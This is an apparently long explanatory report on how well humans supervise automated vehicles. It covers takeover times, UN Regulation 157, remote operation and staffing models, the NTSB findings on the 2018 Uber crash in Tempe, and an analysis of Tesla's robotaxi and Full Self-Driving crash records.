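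The researchers used the results to test a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes in which each outcome's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. For example, heavy traffic can raise a driver's mental workload, which can then make a poor takeover more likely. With such a model, an analyst can use different miss probabilities for a warned driver on an empty road and an unwarned driver in a crowd. The difference could be large, because complex traffic often outweighed the benefit of a warning. The researchers have not yet used a driver's profile and the scenario to predict collisions, and a simulator study of this size can't establish how often customers would crash.

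### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 features. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers can activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allowed up to 130 km/h for those that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre.

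Takeover research offers a rationale for ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate but noted that the driver's state and the circumstances also matter. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure because their data describe averages and do not measure crashes directly.

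Drivers may need longer than ten seconds to recover fully. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. A driver could therefore meet the system's requirement by putting their hands on the wheel in three seconds, but still have a poor understanding of the traffic when they need to change lanes.

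The car also has to know about the problem ten seconds ahead, which is 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit or the end of a permitted stretch of road, but not of a vehicle that cuts in or debris hidden by the lorry ahead. In those cases a ten-second request would come too late, so the automation has to handle the emergency itself.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested takeovers in real Dutch traffic jams with eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners. A hidden driver controlled the car while the participants sat in the back at a dummy wheel, with a screen in place of the windscreen. There were 88 takeover requests, and participants also took control 43 times without being asked, for instance to let other traffic merge. The assessors generally stayed attentive, although Level 3 automation would have allowed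 them to look away. They were experts, and the researchers had told them to monitor the system and think aloud, so ordinary drivers may well behave differently. But their early takeovers illustrate how anticipation can give drivers more time, because a driver who acts before a hazard develops doesn't need to react quickly.

If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car's own manoeuvre may still prevent a crash. A missed response is therefore less likely to lead to a crash than it would be in a Level 2 car, although stopping on a motorway creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

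### Remote advice and remote driving

A remote operator needs as much time to intervene as a driver in the car, plus the time to connect, receive video and send back a command. How much the extra time matters depends on whether the operator is advising the car or driving it.

Time is hardly a constraint when a car that asks for advice can wait safely, because an operator can spend 30 seconds studying the scene. But a car that keeps moving can travel a long way before even a prompt answer arrives. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* cites figures showing that staff at the robotaxi company Cruise answered 98% of requests within three seconds. A car at 45 mph travels 60 metres in three seconds, which is the whole distance in the silent-failure example, and the operator still has to deal with the request after picking it up.

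With remote driving, every delay in the data link reduces the time available to intervene by the same amount. Suppose the video takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.15 seconds to return. The driver in the earlier example, who had 0.2 seconds to spare after the silent failure, would be 0.2 seconds too late if they reacted just as quickly from an office. At 10 mph, the limit Tesla has reported for its own remote driving, the car would move less than two metres during the delay and could then stop in just over one metre.

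A delay that changes is harder to manage than a constant one, because the operator can't learn to allow for it. If the video freezes for two seconds at 45 mph, the car ends up 40 metres beyond the position the operator sees. If the link fails completely, the operator can do nothing, and the car has to stop itself.

Limited information can also slow the remote operator's "understand" step. Cameras may have blind spots or rain on the lens, and a flat screen makes distance harder to judge. The operator doesn't feel the car brake or slide, and may not hear a horn. An operator who joins partway through an event has also missed what led up to it. Remote help can still be useful, but an analyst can't estimate the operator's reaction time by just adding the link delay to a reaction time measured in a driver's seat.

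*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) examines how a remotely supervised fleet could fail. The researchers modelled a passenger service in which a fleet operations centre oversees the cars and a maintenance centre inspects them. They used event sequence diagrams to trace what could follow from an initial problem, and fault trees to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. One tree covers the operations centre's failure to detect that a car needs a fallback. They combined the diagrams and trees with two methods for finding errors in tasks that people and software share.

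The analysis produced 20 high-level hazard scenarios, arising from equipment failures, human errors and unsafe interactions between the two. It emphasises reliable and secure communication between cars and remote staff, and it makes the fleet operator responsible for training, working conditions and checking that a car has adequate connectivity. Because the assessment is qualitative, an operator can use it to identify where the miss probability may be high, but not to estimate that probability.

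### When several cars need the same person

Remote supervision saves labour only if one person covers several cars, but two of those cars may then need help at once. *A Data-Informed Analysis* calculates the staffing needed for motorway merges. It uses road-sensor data to reconstruct the traffic of 1 August 2018 at 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties, then counts how many automated cars needed supervision each second.

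In the model, a merging car needs a supervisor if it and a vehicle in the lane it is joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The calculation assumes that each might accelerate as hard as possible, so its reachable distance is

d = vt + ½at²

where v is its speed, a its maximum acceleration and t the five seconds. A car at 20 metres a second that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared would have a reachable distance of 125 metres. Because the person starts watching before anything goes wrong, this arrangement could in principle catch silent failures, unlike one that waits for the car to ask.

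With a quarter of vehicles automated and no communication between them, Los Angeles County needed 32 supervisors at peak, Orange County 24 and San Bernardino County 22. Assigning one person to each automated car would have required 5,067, 3,406 and 3,400 people respectively, so remote supervision cut the number by more than 99%. In most scenarios, cars that shared their planned movements and made room for each other needed even fewer supervisors. In Los Angeles County, with three-quarters of vehicles automated, the peak fell from 67 to 38.

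Staffing for the average is not enough. The study also uses a standard queueing formula for the share of cars that need a supervisor and find nobody free:

P = (Lᵏ/k!) / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of supervisors and L is the average number of cars that would need one at the same time if there were always enough staff. If L is 8, eight supervisors leave 24% of the cars that need one unsupervised. Twelve leave 5%, and it takes 18 to bring the share below one in 1,000. q can't be lower than this share, because even a supervisor who never makes a mistake can't help a car they aren't watching.

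Larger teams are more efficient. Three counties with a load of 8 each would need 54 supervisors in total to stay below one in 1,000, whereas a single team with the combined load of 24 would need 40. The researchers found a similar benefit from pooling, and it grew as they required higher reliability. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Pooling would help little if a sudden storm or a software fault made hundreds of cars need help in the same minute.

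The five-second horizon also rests on an optimistic view of how quickly people can take over. The researchers justify it partly by noting that more than 80% of the average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' data were under five seconds, but those are averages, mostly from people in a simulator with the road in front of them. If connecting takes three of the five seconds, the supervisor has two left to understand an unfamiliar merge and act. The researchers also note that cars rarely accelerate as hard as the model allows, so the real margin would usually be longer. They leave breaks, the time between tasks and other human factors to future work.

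### Hazards that leave no time

Even an alert, well-trained supervisor sitting in the car can't prevent some crashes. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data was 0.69 seconds. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts that quickly travels 14 metres before touching the brake and another 25 metres before stopping. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit them at about 27 mph. Braking makes the injury less severe but doesn't prevent the crash, so q is 1 for this hazard.

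Sudden steering errors can leave even less time. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres between its side and the edge of its lane, and the automation steers hard enough to accelerate it sideways at 3 metres per second squared. The car crosses the line in about 0.7 seconds, and if another vehicle is alongside, the driver can do little. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver already holding the wheel might counter-steer by reflex, so hands on the wheel may help here even though they made no difference with the stationary obstacle. In other cases the driver has no good option, such as when the car loses braking close behind stopped traffic with vehicles on both sides.

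*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* connects this problem to responsibility. People who lose track of the situation while supervising need time to understand it again, and a sudden failure may not leave them enough. Blaming the driver in such a case wrongly assumes that they could have intervened in time.

The hazard reduction factor, q, cannot be lower than the share of hazards that leave the supervisor no time to act. If one in 100 hazards is of this kind, q is at least 0.01, which is too high for the imaginary car to meet its benchmark. Training can help where there is an early clue, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, because the supervisor can slow down before anyone appears. Where there is no clue, only the developer can change the outcome, by making the error rarer or giving people more time. At a lower speed of 30 mph, the driver who needed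 39 metres to stop would need about 20, and would not hit the pedestrian.

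## How did human oversight fail in the Tempe crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own driving system. The only person inside, safety driver Rafaela Vasquez, spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

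### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on a route that Uber's fleet had covered some 50,000 times. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was crossing well away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
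| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then settles on "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts suppressing its own braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
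| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have helped, because the software was not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict this from their movement.

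Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force very abruptly. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

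If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked to prevent the collision only if it could do so within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

The delay used up nearly all the time left to brake. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. It was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Full braking at that moment would have come close to stopping the car in time and would have made any impact much slower.

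This was a silent failure for the operator. Earlier in the drive, the system had warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took manual control three seconds later. One response is little evidence, but it shows she could react promptly to a warning on a trip when she wasn't reliably watching the road.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with a system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber disabled this system whenever its own automated driving system was on. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

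After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

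The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo stood to benefit from a good result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result in a physical test, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it. The evidence that factory braking would have reduced the harm is fairly strong, although the simulation's 17 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how often it would work on the road.

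### Could an attentive operator have avoided the crash?

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. When the car first detected her, it was still coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet (74 metres) ahead.

This estimate may be too strict. The investigators appear to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time before impact, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps going at 44 mph. If the brakes took effect immediately, the operator could have started braking about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time, leaving about 2.8 seconds from the start of the straight to react. Uber required operators to hover a foot over the brake pedal, so an operator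 following this rule would have needed little of that time to press it.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green rejects the NTSB's conclusion. He points to the low light, Herzberg's dark clothing, her approach from the side and how unlikely it was that anyone would cross there. He also argues that supervising a reliable machine slows people's reactions even when they are looking at the road. In his view, very few supervisors would have avoided her, so looking away made no difference.

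The evidence on how visible Herzberg was is mixed. A police officer driving the car at the scene could see a colleague dressed like her from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably more than the camera had recorded.

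Green is right that an attentive operator would not have been certain to avoid the crash. In the Volvo test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. But most drivers avoided it, so the experiment doesn't support his claim that the operator's looking away had no effect. Full braking just one second before impact would probably have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 39 mph to less than 20. Green's own estimate of how many normal drivers would have failed to avoid her varies from "some" to "many or most".

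### What the cameras recorded

The car had a camera facing the operator. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

The operator's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre. It came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Nothing went wrong that time, so neither the operator nor Uber got any feedback that the safeguard had failed.

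The operator wasn't watching the road, but what she was doing instead is disputed. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data show no such activity before the crash. According to Green, she has said that she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

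The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, according to the NTSB, though Green thinks she had completed it 72 times and crashed on the 73rd. After she had watched the car handle the route that many times, complacency research would predict some loss of attention. That doesn't mean every operator would start watching a television show, but Uber already knew that others were breaking its phone rule.

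### How Uber weakened the safeguard

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One supervised from the driver's seat, and the other, the "event tagger", used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. This let it run more test cars.

The NTSB considers the second person in the car, the tagger, a safeguard. Watching the road was not the tagger's main job, but someone in the passenger seat could notice a danger and remind the driver to pay attention. Once operators worked alone, they had to look away from the road, at least occasionally, to use the tablet. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to see a violation.

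Uber could still have checked the video. Managers told investigators that they made spot checks infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber had no record of how many they made. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody can estimate how common phone use was without knowing the number of checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

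Operators got at least three weeks of training. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber therefore knew that people would cross where its software did not expect them, and it trained operators to respond. The NTSB does not describe any measurement of how often operators succeeded.

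Uber could not have credited its operators with even a tenfold reduction in risk under the rules that Bridges and colleagues set out for chemical plants. The emergency triggered no alarm until it was too late, and nobody regularly audited the operators' performance.

### The missing risk assessment

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the known limits of its software or adequately recognise that operators would become complacent.

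Uber added the one-second delay to reduce false alarms, disabled Volvo's system to prevent interference, and removed the second person to free staff for other cars. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable, but it objects that these choices removed layers of protection and left more of the risk to a single operator whom Uber rarely checked.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Volvo's braking system would prevent 80% of the pedestrian crashes that the operator missed, and a second person would prevent half of the rest. Removing both makes such crashes ten times more frequent, even if the software and the first operator perform as before. Assessors who considered each change separately might accept both, since removing the second person alone only doubles the rate and removing the braking system alone multiplies it by five.

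### The dispute over cause

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

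Green agrees with most of the investigation but finds this conclusion astonishing. If people predictably lose attention when they monitor a reliable machine, he argues, their inattention results from the design. Uber had the time, knowledge and money to prevent it, whereas the operator was responding to conditions Uber had created. He thinks investigators tend to blame the person at the "sharp end", meaning whoever was closest to the accident and had the last chance to stop it.

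He also questions how the NTSB separated a cause from a contributing factor. If the probable cause is whatever happened immediately before the crash, then Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure qualify too. The NTSB criticised the software at length in its findings but did not mention it directly in its statement of probable cause.

Green's objection to "automation complacency" is weaker. He calls the explanation circular because investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash, but in this case they had separate evidence. The video shows the operator looking down for long periods well before anything went wrong. Green also says that the operator could expect a timely takeover request, as in a Level 3 car. But Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road throughout, and Uber had designed its software to give no warning in the first second of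 an emergency.

The two explanations are compatible. Herzberg would probably have survived if either the operator had watched the road or Uber had kept the factory braking on. Green's explanation is more useful for predicting the next crash, because Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, and the next person in the seat faced the same long, uneventful drives with the same lack of checks. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, criticised both the operator and Uber, but he too called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

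The criminal case concerned only the operator's conduct. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. LAist reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which could later become a misdemeanour.

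### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Some of the changes it made reduced the car's dependence on a human operator, and others were meant to make the operator more reliable.

| Before the crash | After testing resumed | Less reliance on the human? |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking off | Both on | Yes, and the warning also helps the operator |
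| Braking suppressed for one second in an emergency | No suppression | Yes |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | Brakes hard to reduce the impact | Yes |
| Past positions lost when an object's classification changed | Past positions kept, and jaywalking considered | Yes, because fewer hazards arise |
| Speeds up to 45 mph | Speeds up to 25 mph | Partly, because both the car and the operator have more time |
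| One operator | Two, with the second also monitoring the road | No, it adds another human |
| Rare video checks | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor | No |
| Up to 10 hours of driving | Up to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat | No |

Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. So both obstacles to keeping the factory braking on could be solved within nine months. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the one-second delay, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

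In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that Uber had fixed that error, but its engineers had revised the software knowing how the crash happened. The simulation doesn't show how the new version would handle a hazard they had not foreseen. For such hazards, Uber would still need the factory braking or an attentive operator.

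Uber also created a separate safety department, expanded its training and began building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building that system. The NTSB also asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety reports from companies testing automated vehicles and to check whether their safeguards, including operator monitoring, were adequate. It urged Arizona to have experts review each company's plans before allowing tests.

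The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the unit. It gives no closing date for either recommendation to NHTSA.

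## What do the records of supervised vehicles show?

The Tempe investigation explains how one supervisor failed, but one crash can't show how often supervisors fail. Fleet records cover far more driving. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Tesla's reports are especially useful because they cover robotaxis with an employee aboard, robotaxis without one, and customers' own cars.

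### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). TechSpot reports that each car carried a safety monitor, an employee who usually sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene if the system failed.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 reported crashes. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, gives an estimated distance of 800,000 paid miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, attributes this rate to the news site Electrek.

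The rate is uncertain because it is based on only 14 crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is then 7.7 to 23.5 crashes over the same distance, or one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

This range doesn't account for any error in the mileage. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If "paid miles" leaves out the driving between passengers, the cars covered more than 800,000 miles and the true crash rate was lower.

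Gioino compares the robotaxis with two estimates for human drivers. Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles would mean about 3.5 collisions in 800,000 miles. NHTSA's figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which TechSpot says covers police-reported crashes, would mean 1.6 crashes. Both are well below 7.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the three figures cover different kinds of events, which is a larger problem for the comparison.

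For almost a year, Tesla withheld every description of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how serious the crashes were. Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces 17 reports and labels each by who or what made the contact. The table covers the first 14.

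| Who made the contact | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 6 | Two SUVs, a pedicab, a scooter and a bus hit Teslas that were stopped or creeping forward, and a car reversed into a moving one |
| The automation | 7 | Teslas hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, a pole, a dog and two kerbs |
| A remote operator | 1 | The operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence |

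Few people would call the police after scraping a mirror on a trailer hitch. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes causing only property damage go unreported. If the same share of all crashes went unreported, the human rate would be one crash every 200,000 miles, which is also TechSpot's adjusted figure. That rate probably still leaves out many of the lightest contacts.

Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions also leaves out low-speed contacts. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, Tesla counts a collision if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. When a car backs into a pole at 1 mph, its speed changes too little to meet that threshold. Three of the automation's seven contacts happened at 4 mph or less.

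Leaving out the six crashes that other people caused would make the robotaxis look better, but human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights, so a fair comparison would have to leave out such crashes for both. Fault can also be hard to assign. In one case, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was creeping forward at 2 mph to yield, and the monitor sought medical care. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, the SUV's driver was technically at fault, but the Tesla's excessive caution may have contributed.

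Road type also affects the comparison with human drivers. By autumn 2026, Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports. None of the crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed beforehand was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The human averages include long highway trips, where drivers have few chances to hit a parked truck.

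The reports also contain errors. Tesla first listed the creeping-car crash as property damage only, and later corrected it to an injury with hospitalisation. Electrek (2026) noticed a contradiction in a June 2026 report. According to the description, the Tesla "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but the Tesla's movement is recorded as "Backing".

The monitors didn't prevent any of the automation's seven contacts. But someone in the passenger seat can't see a kerb behind the rear wheel and may struggle to judge whether a mirror will clear a hitch. The same monitor might do much better with a pedestrian ahead. The records are also crash reports, so they omit the times a monitor stopped the car before a crash.

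### Robotaxis without monitors

Tesla began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, divides the 43 reports into 19 crashes with a monitor and 24 without. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which works out to one crash every 83,000 miles. With 24 crashes, the 95% range is roughly one every 56,000 to 130,000 miles. This overlaps with the range for the first 14 crashes, so the true rates may not differ.

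With no supervisor, q is 1 and the crash rate equals the hazard rate. If only the monitor had changed, dividing the monitored crash rate by the unmonitored one would therefore give an estimate of q, the monitors' miss probability. The ratio is about 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Chance may explain some of this, but Tesla also had months to improve the software and could choose where and when to drop the monitors. Both counts also include crashes in which someone else hit a stationary Tesla, which a monitor could hardly have prevented.

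Outsiders can't make a better comparison without knowing how far the monitored cars drove after January. NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit mileage, as Senator Markey's office (2026) complained in a letter to the agency.

Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But driverless mileage also grew rapidly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla claimed on 22 July to have driven just over 380,000 unsupervised miles. If that figure was current, the fleet drove roughly 1.5 million miles in August and September, and crashes per mile fell.

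Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" depends on what counts as notable, since a remote operator had driven one of its cars into a tree stump in Houston in May.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* summarises Tesla's October safety report, which covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployment, and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

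If Tesla's benchmark is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of recording no injury crashes. The record suggests, at 95% confidence, that the fleet causes less than one injury crash per million miles. This is good evidence that the automation seldom hurts anyone on the streets Tesla has chosen for it. The evidence on pedestrians is far weaker, because average human drivers would also have about a 60% chance of recording zero.

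Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore leaves out a crash that sent someone to hospital after another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. This exclusion seems reasonable, provided the human benchmark follows the same rule.

According to AutoGuide, the report also excludes both cars with monitors and test versions of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The test versions have steering wheels and human drivers. Four of them crashed in September 2026, one on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph, and two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so the public can't tell who was at fault or whether the driver tried to intervene.

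Waymo, whose robotaxis have no employee aboard, publishes enough data for firmer comparisons. It reports 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its human benchmark, a 93% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 94. Its comparisons by injury and airbag deployment include 95% confidence intervals. Waymo produced these figures itself, but comparing crashes by outcome separates kerb scrapes from serious collisions.

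### Crashes with a remote operator driving

In five of Tesla's reported crashes, a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two latest, both from August 2026. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the operator drove it into the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator driving along an alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

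Two of the three crashes happened in Austin while a monitor was aboard, and the third was the collision with the Houston tree stump. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't move, and the remote operator drove it into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the monitor was behind the wheel both times. The second human didn't prevent either crash, although a monitor who has just asked for help may be slow to overrule the person giving it.

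In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. The operator's mistake then created the danger, so these crashes count as harmful interventions rather than missed hazards. Delay in the video link might have contributed, but the reports don't establish this. The damage was small because the cars were moving slowly.

Lambert says that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because the data consist of crash reports. The MIT study of Autopilot had the opposite problem, since it started from disengagements. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* reports that Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take control. The five crashes would be alarming if there were only 50 takeovers, but if there were 50,000, they would suggest that operators usually manage well.

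Even the count of five remote-driving crashes depends on reading the descriptions in the reports. Motorhead notes that two of the reports don't identify a remote operator in the driver-type field, and that Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five. An analyst who searched only the data fields would find three of the crashes. Until May 2026, the public couldn't read the descriptions that revealed the other two.

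Waymo's remote staff advise the car instead of driving it. The company told Senator Markey that it had not used remote driving, according to UA.News. It has a tool that lets trained staff move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, Motorhead found no case of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

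An agent's advice can still be wrong. In the Austin case that the NTSB described, a Waymo agent's mistaken answer sent a stopped car past a school bus with its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt and there was no collision, so the error doesn't appear in a count of crashes. NHTSA is also examining recent reports of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, and a crash count doesn't include those incidents either. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal want NHTSA to make companies report traffic violations and incidents involving school buses even if there is no crash.

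### Customers supervising Full Self-Driving

Customers, rather than employees, do most supervised driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, change lanes and handle junctions, but is still a Level 2 system.

Tesla Mag reports Tesla's October 2026 figures for North America. Over 12 months, cars with FSD engaged covered 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, which Tesla defines as collisions that deploy an airbag or other restraint.

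| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6.0 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 0.66 million |

With 1,579 events, the uncertainty from chance is only about 5% either way. Any serious error would have to come from how Tesla counts collisions or from differences between the groups.

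Tesla executives have made even stronger claims. The company's chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, according to the letter from Markey and Blumenthal, which draws on a May 2026 Reuters investigation. The senators object to Tesla's comparison with the average US vehicle because Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment but used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many less severe crashes. They also object that Tesla compared fairly new cars with a much older national fleet, much of which lacks modern safety features.

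Tesla replies that towing is the closest match among the federal datasets it considered, since police reports include many minor crashes and the fatality database includes only the worst ones. The senators say federal data on airbag deployments were available. If so, Tesla could have used a better match, and the ninefold difference is probably too large.

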